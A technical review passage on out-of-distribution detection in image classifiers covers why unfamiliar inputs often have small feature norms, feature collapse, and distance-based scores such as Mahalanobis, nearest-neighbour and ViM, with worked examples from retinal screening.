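In image classifiers, the features of an unfamiliar input often lie close to zero rather than far outside the training features. The familiarity hypothesis offers an explanation. Training produces units that respond to patterns useful for telling the training classes apart, such as a haemorrhage or an enlarged optic cup. A photograph of a dog contains few of those patterns, so few units respond strongly and the feature vector has a small norm, or length. According to the hypothesis, detectors of new classes work mainly because familiar features are absent, and responses to new features contribute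 little.

Measurements on several networks fit this account. *DAVIS* (2026) found that the mean, spread and maximum of the activations were all higher for in-distribution images than for OOD images in most feature dimensions, and that the maximum separated the two groups better than the mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with photographs of house numbers. The feature vectors of these photographs were shorter than those of CIFAR-10 images and aligned less closely with the weights of the predicted class.

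A detector that flags inputs for lacking familiar features makes predictable mistakes. A cataract that blurs the view of a healthy retina suppresses those features, so it can cause a false alarm. A photograph with obvious diabetic retinopathy and a small lesion of an unknown kind activates the usual features, so the detector can fail to flag it. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) makes the more general point that detectors that use only familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network does not represent.

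Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, examined how the loss of activation affects a network's output. They trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on shifted data, such as noisy images or sketches in place of photographs. They measured the size of each shift by training a small model to tell the training data from the test data. As the shift grew, the networks' predictions moved closer to a constant. This constant was usually near the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each label in the training set.

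Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix that amplifies a few directions, and training inputs lie mostly in those directions. Shifted inputs lie partly outside them, so they shrink from layer to layer. This leaves the contribution of the biases, which by themselves produce nearly the optimal constant. In networks trained to predict a mean and a variance, the predicted variance rose with the shift, so the drift is not just a fading of all outputs towards zero.

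The drift toward a constant prediction helps a confidence-based detector only if that prediction has low confidence. Suppose that 95% of a screening programme's training photographs show healthy eyes. A network that falls back on the label frequencies then gives a picture of a dog a 95% probability of being a healthy eye, which looks like a confident diagnosis. The features may still show that the picture is unfamiliar, since a real healthy eye would have activated far more of them.

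A designer can also choose a task whose optimal constant prediction leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, so the optimal constant prediction favours abstaining. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier, which cannot abstain, kept naming classes.

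These results do not necessarily contradict the proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks become highly confident far from the training data, because the proof concerns inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers, whereas Kang and colleagues tested mostly realistic images and text. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that a regression network with few inputs and no normalisation does diverge, because nothing bounds its output. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (images altered to mislead a network), and say they do not fully understand when the drift occurs.

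### Why deviation can point inwards

If unfamiliar inputs have small feature norms, a detector that looks only for unusually large features will miss them. A detector that measures distance from the overall mean can miss them too. Suppose two classes form clusters at −10 and 10 along one feature direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input that activates neither class's pattern lies at 0, ten standard deviations from both clusters but exactly at the overall mean. Measuring distance to the nearest class mean would detect this input.

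That remedy can fail when classes differ in their typical norm. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined SwinV2-B, a large image network whose feature norms varied widely between and within classes. They measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. Images with small feature norms consistently looked familiar, whether they were in-distribution or not. Shrinking the features of OOD images made detection worse, and enlarging them improved it. The same effect explains why such detectors often accept plain black or single-colour images as in-distribution, since these images produce little activation.

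Müller and Hein also dispute the general rule that OOD inputs have smaller norms. They point out that the evidence for it comes mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time, and that the rule does not hold for all modern models. A small norm therefore helps identify OOD inputs in some networks, but anyone building a detector has to check the direction of the effect in their own network.

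*Stochastic Embeddings* (Nguyen, Aldea and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian approximations to measure how much an input's embedding (its feature vector) varies under random perturbations. Counterintuitively, in-distribution embeddings varied more than OOD ones. This does not contradict the earlier finding that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, because that uncertainty is a spread of predictions, not of features.

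Dropout shows how small norms could contribute to low feature variance. If dropout switches off half of the units at random and doubles the rest to keep the average unchanged, a unit with activation $a$ becomes either 0 or $2a$, so its variance is $a^2$. An input with half the usual activations therefore has a quarter of the usual feature variance, even if the network has learned nothing about it. Norms are probably not the whole explanation, since Nguyen and colleagues report better separation when they consider the unit hypersphere, on which every vector has length 1. Whatever the cause, a detector that treats high feature variance as a sign of unfamiliarity could rank unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones.

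### Feature collapse

An unfamiliar input may also fully activate the familiar features. This can happen through feature collapse, in which a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same features. Ordinary training permits this because the loss depends only on the labels, so separating two inputs does not reduce the loss if no label depends on the difference between them.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, the amount of bleeding $x_1$ and the colour of the background $x_2$, and has to predict a diagnosis that depends only on $x_1$. The feature $h = x_1$ is enough for this task. If $x_2$ lay between −1 and 1 in training, the input (1, 50) is far outside that range, but it gives $h = 1$, as does the ordinary input (1, 0), so no score computed from $h$ can distinguish the two. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes this outcome more likely because it shrinks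 any weight on $x_2$ that does not help to predict the labels.

Collapse may matter little for the dog, which lacks most of the features of a retina. The network is more likely to miss a tenth disease, because no label required it to recognise the lesion that sets that disease apart. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for confidently mistaking a new class for a similar known one.

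### Preserving distances

One remedy is to require that inputs which are far apart stay apart in feature space. For a network with features $f(x)$, the requirement is a two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, bound:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert, \qquad 0 < L_1 \le L_2 .$$

The lower bound prevents collapse. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the features, which would make familiar inputs look unfamiliar.

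Residual layers make such a bound possible. A residual block adds a learned function $g$ to its input, so its output is $x + g(x)$. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz constant $c$, meaning that it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $c$. By the triangle inequality,

$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert x + g(x) - x' - g(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

If $c$ is less than 1, the learned part cannot cancel the difference between two inputs. Once $c$ reaches 1, $g(x) = -x$ becomes possible, which turns every input into zero.

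Spectral normalisation keeps $c$ small. It estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor exceeds a chosen limit. Since ReLU never increases distances, the constant for the learned part is at most the product of the limits for its layers. Two layers with a limit of 0.7 each give a constant of at most 0.49.

Three methods from 2020 and 2021 made this approach popular, partly because they estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single run of one network:

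- DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification, 2020) compares an input's features with a learned centre for each class. Instead of spectral normalisation, it uses a penalty that keeps the gradient of the output with respect to the input near a fixed size. The penalty applies only at the training inputs, so it encourages sensitivity without guaranteeing it elsewhere.
- SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, 2020) combines residual layers and spectral normalisation with an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer.
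- DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty, 2021) trains an ordinary classifier with residual layers and spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. Low density under these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the classifier's prediction indicates aleatoric uncertainty.

The guarantee weakens with each added block, because the factors multiply. For ten residual blocks with $c = 0.5$, the lower factor is $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$ and the upper factor is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so a distance of 1 between two inputs may become anything from 0.001 to 58. If two pairs of photographs are equally far apart as inputs, their distances in feature space could differ by a factor of about 59,000 without violating the bound. With $c = 0.1$, the range is only 0.35 to 2.6, but then the ten blocks can hardly rearrange the inputs, which makes classification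 harder.

The calculation also leaves out layers that reduce the number of dimensions. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reduces a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels from 150,528 numbers to 2,048 in its last features. No network can satisfy the lower bound for all possible images after such a reduction. At best, the bound holds on the much smaller set of realistic photographs.

Preserving pixel distances perfectly would still not be ideal, because a change in brightness can move an image further than a new lesion does. Suppose a greyscale photograph of the same size has pixel values between 0 and 1. A new lesion that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 moves the photograph by $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25} = 5$, while brightening all 50,176 pixels by 0.05 moves it by about 11.2. A detector of new diseases needs features that respond more to the lesion than to the brightening, so the network still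 has to learn which differences matter.

Müller and Hein note that Gaussian mixture methods such as DDU have worked on small datasets when training was modified, but that attempts to apply them to existing networks for ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) have failed. Most people who need a detector already have a trained network and can't easily retrain it with spectral normalisation, so the effect of ordinary training choices matters more to them.

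### The effect of the training recipe

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) isolated that effect by holding the architecture and training data fixed. They tested 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The recipes included adversarial training, many kinds of data augmentation and longer modern training schedules. The eight OOD test sets ranged from objects similar to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

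Detection tended to improve with classifier accuracy up to that of the standard model, 76.19% (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that point the correlation was −0.082, which is weak evidence that higher accuracy harms detection but does show that the extra accuracy brought no general benefit. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, which compresses the features and increases the overlap between in-distribution and OOD inputs.

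The combination of model and detector accounted for 21.05% of the variance in AUROC, more than either did alone and second only to the type of OOD data, at 34.22%. SCALE, a detector that rescales activations, had the best average rank, but its results varied a lot between recipes. It performed close to its best on the standard model, on which researchers usually develop such methods. A published ranking based on one standard network may therefore not apply to a hospital's network.

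Krumpl and colleagues also checked whether detectors merely pick out difficult images. The table shows AUROC for three scores. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to nearby training features, and GRAM compares activation statistics in shallow and deep layers with those of the training data.

| Score | Correctly classified vs OOD | Misclassified vs OOD | Correctly classified vs misclassified |
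|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The highest predicted probability often failed to distinguish OOD images from in-distribution images that the network had misclassified. GRAM separated OOD images equally well from correctly classified and misclassified in-distribution images, but it was no better than chance at telling those two groups apart. A clinic that wants to catch both unfamiliar images and wrong diagnoses would need a second score alongside GRAM.

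For models trained with modern recipes or strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM or relative Mahalanobis distance. They base this advice on experiments with one architecture, although a preliminary test on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, gave similar results.

A smaller study, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026), suggests that compact classes can also hurt detection. Ray trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on house numbers, 50 unrelated object classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise. Some networks used CenterLoss, an extra loss term that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. The detector was a small network trained to recognise OOD inputs from a Mahalanobis distance and two other measures.

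CenterLoss slightly improved classification, but the average AUROC was lower with it (0.9366) than without it (0.9483). Ray suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance matrix and leave less room between classes for unfamiliar inputs to stand out. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

Ray also compared features from two layers with features from the last layer alone, using CenterLoss in both cases. Adding the second layer raised the average from 0.9270 to 0.9366. The gain came from house numbers (0.8988 to 0.9163) and noise (0.9857 to 0.9980), while the result for unrelated objects barely changed (0.8967 to 0.8955). This pattern is plausible because earlier layers retain texture and colour, which distinguish house numbers from CIFAR-10 images better than they distinguish one kind of object from another.

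Each comparison used a single random seed, so neither result is secure. When Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five seeds, its average AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. If the other versions vary as much, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so chance alone could produce gains of 0.0117 and 0.0096.

The preprint's detector had also trained on 5,000 of the house-number images, so the remaining ones were not a new kind of input. Ray claims that leaving house numbers out of this training lowered their AUROC to 0.8914. But in the results table, 0.8914 is the AUROC for the CIFAR-100 objects, and the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.9163 to 0.9222.

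The lack of repeated runs and the misread table matter more than the preprint having only one author. Its findings are best treated as hypotheses, which are quick to test because training takes under 20 minutes on one graphics processor. On their own, they do not justify removing CenterLoss from a working system.

### Practical choices

The last layer before the output is a sensible starting point because the network already computes its features, and unfamiliar inputs tend to reduce activation most in the later layers. But these features have lost much of the information that the labels did not require. An earlier layer is more likely to reflect a change of camera, which is useful for detecting image-quality problems but a nuisance for detecting new diseases.

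Using several layers can cover both kinds of change. GRAM's steady results across recipes support this more strongly than Ray's single comparison, although GRAM also differs from other detectors in the statistics it uses. Joining the layers into one vector of 640 features produces a covariance matrix with 205,120 distinct entries, too many for a small clinic to estimate well from a few thousand photographs. Scoring each layer separately requires fewer estimates and also shows whether texture or content triggered an alarm.

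Normalisation here means dividing each feature vector by its norm, so that only its direction counts. Müller and Hein found that this consistently improved Mahalanobis-based detection across 44 ImageNet models. In SwinV2-B, it brought the classes' variances closer to the shared variance, cutting a measure of the difference from 0.26 to 0.12. In a vision transformer whose classes already had similar variances, the measure stayed at 0.05. Normalisation also prevents a false alarm described in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024), in which an ordinary picture of a cat looks OOD because its feature vector has an unusually high norm.

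However, normalisation discards any information in the norm. The features (10, 0) and (0.1, 0) become identical, even though the second has only 1% of the first's norm. If unfamiliar inputs have small norms in a given network, the norm is worth keeping as a separate score. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* similarly checks the direction of the features and filters out inputs with small norms.

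The features can come from the classifier itself or from a network pretrained on a larger and more varied dataset. The pretrained network is more likely to preserve differences that the clinic's nine labels don't require, which reduces the risk of collapse. But the classifier's own features are more closely related to its decisions, and they may represent subtle retinal lesions that a general-purpose network doesn't capture.

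Pretrained networks also differ widely in how well they separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In Müller and Hein's tests with plain Mahalanobis distance, SwinV2-B missed 58.2% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution ones. A vision transformer missed only 31.3%, although it was the less accurate classifier (84.5% against 87.1%). Benchmarks can also overstate how well a pretrained network detects new classes if its pretraining data contained those classes. A clinic could compare candidate networks more fairly by removing one known disease from the classifier's training set and measuring how well each network's representation separates that disease from the rest, provided that the disease was also absent from the pretraining data.

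## Measuring distance from the training features

Once a clinic has chosen a network and a layer, each photograph $x$ has a feature vector $\phi(x)$ with $d$ entries. A detector then converts that vector into a single score that is higher for less familiar inputs. Researchers developed the basic scores between 2018 and 2022, and much of the newer work corrects particular faults in them. The scores differ mainly in which directions of feature space they weight most heavily.

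### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the score on which most later ones build. They model the features of each class as a Gaussian with its own mean. All classes share one covariance matrix, which describes how the features spread around their class mean. With $C$ classes and $n$ training examples, $n_c$ of them in class $c$, the estimates are

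$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top .$$

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\mathrm{M}}(x) = \min_c D_c^2(x), \qquad D_c^2(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The detector stores the $C$ means and the inverse covariance matrix, which for nine classes and 512 features are $4{,}608$ and $262{,}144$ numbers. It can rescale each new feature vector once, which takes $d^2$ multiplications, and then compute ordinary distances to the $C$ rescaled means. These steps take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the network.

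Suppose that two equally frequent classes have means (0, 0) and (10, 0) and a shared covariance of diag(4, 0.25), so the standard deviation within each class is 2 along the first direction and 0.5 along the second. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the first mean, but (3, 0) is an unremarkable 1.5 standard deviations away, while (0, 3) is 6 standard deviations away. Their squared Mahalanobis distances from that mean are therefore $9/4 = 2.25$ and $9/0.25 = 36$.

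A classifier's probabilities do not reflect this difference. In the Gaussian model they depend only on the gap between the squared distances to the two class means. The squared distances are 0 and 25 at (0, 0), and 36 and 61 at (0, 3). The gap is 25 at both points, so both get the same label with the same probability, close to 1. In general, $D_c^2$ contains the term $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$, which is the same for every class and therefore cancels from the probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in the features, as in the last layer of an ordinary classifier.

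Lee and colleagues use this equivalence to argue that a trained classifier's features might follow such Gaussians. But many other feature distributions also lead to linear class scores, so the argument is only suggestive and the assumption needs to be checked on real features.

Lee and colleagues also combined scores from several layers in a weighted average, using logistic regression on validation examples to learn the weights. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain score detected 54.5% of house numbers and the weighted average detected 91.5%. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) left out the weighted average from its comparison because finding the best weights requires explicit OOD data. Lee and colleagues report that they could also tune the method on in-distribution examples alone without losing performance.

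With this model, the clinic can easily add a tenth disease without retraining the network. It computes the new mean and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_{10}$ for that disease, then replaces $\Sigma$ with $\tfrac{9}{10}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{10}\Sigma_{10}$. The new class gets a tenth of the weight even if it has only a dozen photographs, whose features can vary in at most eleven directions. Along all other directions, the update shrinks the variance by 10%, which raises every squared distance by 11%, so the clinic would have to reset its threshold.

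### Subtracting the overall distance

Summing over hundreds of directions can drown a difference that appears in only a few. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance to correct this. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features regardless of class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtracts the distance to it:

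$$s_{\mathrm{R}}(x) = \min_c D_c^2(x) - D_0^2(x), \qquad D_0^2(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_0).$$

Up to a constant and a factor, this score compares the probability of the features under the best-fitting class with their probability under the training data as a whole. It roughly doubles the storage and computation required.

In the two-class example, the overall mean is (5, 0). The class means lie 5 units either side of it, which adds 25 to the variance along the first direction, so the overall covariance is diag(29, 0.25). The relative scores are

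$$(3,0):\; 2.25 - \frac{4}{29} \approx 2.11, \qquad (0,3):\; 36 - \left(\frac{25}{29} + 36\right) \approx -0.86 .$$

The ranking has reversed, and (3, 0) now looks less familiar than (0, 3). The two classes have the same mean and variance along the second direction, so both distances include the same 36, which cancels in the subtraction.

The relative distance helps when the directions that the classes share contain only noise. Ren and colleagues simulated features in 1,024 dimensions, with two classes centred at −1 and 1 along the first dimension and OOD inputs centred at −3 and 3. The other dimensions had the same distribution for every input, and the standard deviation was 0.25 in every dimension. An OOD input lies on average eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean along the first dimension, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the other 1,023 dimensions make the squared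 distances of any two inputs differ at random, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 \times 1{,}023} \approx 64$. Because this noise was about as large as the signal, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.831, while the relative distance separated the two groups perfectly.

Real features showed a similar pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The OOD images lay further out than in-distribution images along the 120 directions with the largest variance, and about as far out along the rest. Subtracting the overall distance raised AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. Using only the highest-variance directions did nearly as well, reaching 0.797 with the best number of directions, 76, but finding that number required OOD data.

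The benefit of using the relative distance depends on how much irrelevant variation the features retain. For a vision transformer that had not been fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the relative distance raised AUROC from 0.672 to 0.799. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance was slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.944 against 0.931 for the relative distance. They suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the features that don't help distinguish the classes.

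The same subtraction is harmful when the shift occurs along a shared direction. In the two-class example, every point $(0, t)$ has a relative score of −0.86, so an input at (0, 300) would look as typical of its class as the class mean. A new camera could cause such a shift if it changed the colour of every photograph in a way unrelated to the diagnosis. A tenth disease could too, if its lesion activated a direction along which the nine known classes do not differ. The relative distance therefore helps with near OOD inputs only when they differ from the known classes along directions that separate those classes.

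Ren and colleagues tested only near OOD inputs, so their experiments do not measure this harm. Müller and Hein's detailed results for three networks give limited evidence of it. On ConvNeXtV2-B, the relative distance missed fewer images of new object classes than the ordinary distance (28.1% against 30.3%) but more images of textures (33.2% against 30.4%). On the other two networks, it missed fewer images of both kinds.

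### Normalising before fitting

Mahalanobis++, the 2025 variant by Müller and Hein, replaces each feature vector with $\phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$. The training features must be normalised before the means and covariance are estimated, and each new input's features must be normalised before scoring. Normalising only the new inputs would compare vectors on different scales. Storage stays the same, and normalising each new input adds about $d$ multiplications and a square root.

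Normalisation can be expected to help because Gaussian features in many dimensions should all have nearly the same norm. For 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the norm is about 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. SwinV2-B also has 1,024 features, but its norms vary too widely to fit this prediction. After normalisation, the features matched a Gaussian more closely. False alarms also became more evenly spread, coming from 728 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 634.

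The improvement was clearest on 17 synthetic tests, which use noise or very simple images that any detector should reject. A detector fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed 10 tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with a vision transformer trained on images and captions, whereas Mahalanobis++ failed none with either model.

However, normalisation made detection worse in three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers whose norms already matched those expected under a Gaussian. The third was ResNet-50, where the average share of OOD images missed rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. When normalisation was applied before computing the *relative* distance, that network's share rose from 62.5% to 70.4%. Someone using a ResNet should therefore compare both versions before adopting the newer, normalised one.

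### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

A Gaussian describes a class badly if its features form a curved or divided cluster. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoided the assumption by comparing each input with the individual training examples. They normalise all features to $z = \phi/\lVert\phi\rVert$, sort the training features by their distance from the new one and take the $k$-th:

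$$s_{k}(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

Because all vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The ranking therefore depends only on angles. Sun and colleagues found that distances between a standard classifier's features did not perform well without normalisation, so this step is essential to their method.

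The score is also a simple density estimate. If $k$ of $n$ training points lie within distance $r$, the density nearby is roughly proportional to $k/(n r^d)$, so for a fixed $k$, a large $r$ means a low density. In the two-class example with 1,000 examples per class and no normalisation, the nearest training point would typically be about 0.07 from (3, 0) and 1.6 from (0, 3). These distances reflect the different spreads along the two directions without requiring an estimate of the covariance matrix.

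Sun and colleagues support their choice of nearest neighbours with a statistical test that rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class. The test alone is weak evidence against Mahalanobis scores, because with thousands of examples it can reject the assumption over departures that barely affect detection. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, nearest neighbours missed an average of 29.2% of images across five OOD sets, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. However, the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five sets.

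The choice of $k$ determines how much stray training examples affect the score. With $k = 1$, a single mislabelled dog in the training set makes similar dogs look familiar. With $k = 50$, the value Sun and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, one dog makes almost no difference. But a new case of the rare condition with a dozen training photographs can then look unfamiliar too, because its fiftieth neighbour must belong to some other condition. A clinic that wants rare cases to count as familiar needs a $k$ smaller than the number of examples of the rarest condition.

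Storage and computation grow with the training set. For 10,000 photographs with 512 features each, a nearest-neighbour detector stores 5.12 million numbers, about 19 times as many as the Mahalanobis distance requires, and an exact search uses all of them for every input. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports total times on five OOD sets, with ImageNet as the training data: 258 seconds for nearest neighbours and 75 for a Mahalanobis-based method. Approximate search can be considerably faster, but it occasionally returns the wrong neighbours.

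### The component outside the main subspace

Training features often vary mostly within a subspace of fewer dimensions. ViM (virtual-logit matching, 2022) measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside it. The method shifts the features so that the classifier's biases disappear, then finds the $m$ directions in which the training features extend furthest. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $Q$, the residual is

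$$\rho(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - QQ^\top\phi(x) \rVert .$$

If $Q$ contains only the first direction of the two-class example, the residual is 0 for (3, 0) and 3 for (0, 3).

ViM then treats the residual as evidence for an extra class called "unknown". Let $\ell_c$ be the classifier's raw score for class $c$. The detector's score is the probability of the extra class,

$$s_{\mathrm{V}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\rho(x)}}{e^{\alpha\rho(x)} + \sum_c e^{\ell_c(x)}},$$

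where $\alpha$ scales the residuals so that their training average equals the average highest raw score. Suppose that the raw scores for two classes are 8 and 2. A scaled residual of 4 gives the unknown class a probability of 0.02, while a scaled residual of 12 gives 0.98.

The detector stores $m \times d$ numbers in addition to the classifier's weights and needs about as many multiplications per input. It was the fastest of the four methods in the timing test by Liu and colleagues, at 54 seconds. It also avoids inverting a covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance along each direction, so an error in a tiny variance has a large effect, whereas the residual counts all the excluded directions equally.

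ViM can miss an input that lies far out along a main direction. The point (100, 0) has no residual, and the classifier's raw score for the second class is very high there, so both parts of the formula indicate a familiar input. The point's squared Mahalanobis distance from the second class mean, however, is $90^2/4 = 2{,}025$. ViM also relies on low-variance directions, which contributed little but noise when Ren and colleagues compared CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10. ViM is likely to work best when unfamiliar inputs activate combinations of features that the training data never used.

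### Estimating the density of the features

Another approach is to estimate the probability density of the training features and flag inputs where it is low. DDU does this with one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance. If the classes are equally frequent, are far apart and share a covariance, density ranks inputs in almost the same order as $s_{\mathrm{M}}$.

Ma, Colburn and Principe (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Method for Uncertainty Quantification and OOD Detection*, instead place a small Gaussian bump on every training feature, ignoring the labels, and average the bumps:

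$$\psi(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

A low $\psi$ indicates an unfamiliar input. The estimate requires the same storage and exact-search computation as nearest neighbours. On three interlocking spirals, it followed the shape of the training data closely, which DDU's single Gaussian per class could not do.

The result depends on the bump width $h$, which Ma and colleagues set to 0.35 for CIFAR-10. At that width, a training feature at distance 1 contributes about 200,000 times as much as one at distance 2, so the score depends almost entirely on the nearest few examples. Beyond a distance of about 5, 32-bit arithmetic rounds every contribution to zero, and the detector can no longer rank distant inputs. Directly computing the logarithm of the sum avoids this problem.

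In a test with house numbers, the density estimate had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.929 for DDU. Ma and colleagues chose the width that maximised AUROC, so this small lead is weak evidence that their method is better. A more flexible density model is not necessarily a better detector. When Ren and colleagues replaced their Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a neural network that can represent complicated densities, the relative score for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 fell from 0.810 to 0.783.

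Low density is also not the same as a high chance of error. Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, measured the distances from ImageNet photographs to their nearest training features. These distances detected photographs of classes outside the training set about as well as the classifier's highest probability did (AUROC 0.816 against 0.818), but they were much worse at predicting the classifier's mistakes (0.772 against 0.844). This is probably because many mistakes occur in crowded regions where two classes overlap, and distances there are small.

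Ramalho and Miranda therefore trained a small network that takes both the neighbours and the classifier's confidence as input. They trained it on the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions for the training images, without any OOD data. This raised the two figures to 0.862 and 0.846.

### Combining support, geometry and layers

Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, combine three properties of an input's features into one epistemic score. For systems that draw a box around each pedestrian in a video, they compare the features inside each box with those from a calibration set.

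The local support term adds up one vector for each of the 100 nearest calibration features. Each vector points from the neighbour towards the input and has a length of about $e^{-r}/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between them. Vectors from neighbours on opposite sides cancel out, so an input in the middle of the calibration features gets a low score, while one at the edge gets a high score. But the vectors also shrink with distance. If all 100 neighbours lie in the same direction, the total is about 37 at a distance of 1 and 0.03 at a distance of 5. A very distant input could therefore look well supported, unless the later rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 corrects for this.

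The local geometry term measures how many directions the 50 nearest features occupy. Let $p_i$ be the share of their variance along principal direction $i$. The effective rank is

$$r_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad \epsilon_{\mathrm{rank}} = 1 - \frac{r_{\mathrm{eff}} - 1}{d - 1}.$$

If the variance is split evenly between two directions, the effective rank is 2. A low rank raises the score because Kumar and colleagues interpret it as a collapse of the local structure. However, 50 neighbours can span at most 50 directions, so with 256 features the term cannot fall below about 0.81 before rescaling. Part of its value therefore reflects the number of neighbours rather than the input.

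The third term is one minus the average cosine similarity between the features at successive layers, on the theory that familiar inputs change more consistently as they pass through the network. Cosine similarity requires vectors of equal length, so an implementation has to convert the features to a common length. Even then, the tenth entry in one layer may not represent the same thing as the tenth in the next, so a low similarity can be normal for a given network.

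The final score is a weighted average of the three terms. Kumar and colleagues choose the weights partly to minimise its correlation with a separate aleatoric score, which is the Mahalanobis distance to a single overall Gaussian. They reason that blur and occlusion move features away from the overall mean. This conflicts with Bayesian regression on fixed features, where the same distance measures epistemic uncertainty. A blurred pedestrian and an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian can both lie far from the mean, so the distance alone does not identify the cause.

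The experiments covered eight detection models and three collections of pedestrian videos. Across 21,324 detections in one collection, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.048. Low correlation was a goal when choosing the weights, so this result does not prove that the scores measure different kinds of uncertainty. Correlations for individual models and collections reached 0.197, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 0.082.

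The Mahalanobis score tended to be higher for badly placed boxes, and its correlation with box accuracy was about −0.5 on the same collection. The epistemic score was nearly unrelated to box accuracy, but it fell from 0.57 for the smallest model in one family to 0.24 for the largest, as one would expect if larger models had learned more.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a controller that used both scores to choose among five model sizes for each video frame. It used 58.2% less computation than always running the largest model, and box accuracy differed by only 0.4%. A version with a single combined uncertainty saved 44.6%, so separating the scores evidently helped the controller decide when to run a larger model. But Kumar and colleagues did not report an AUROC for separating OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, so the three-part score remains unproven as an OOD detector.

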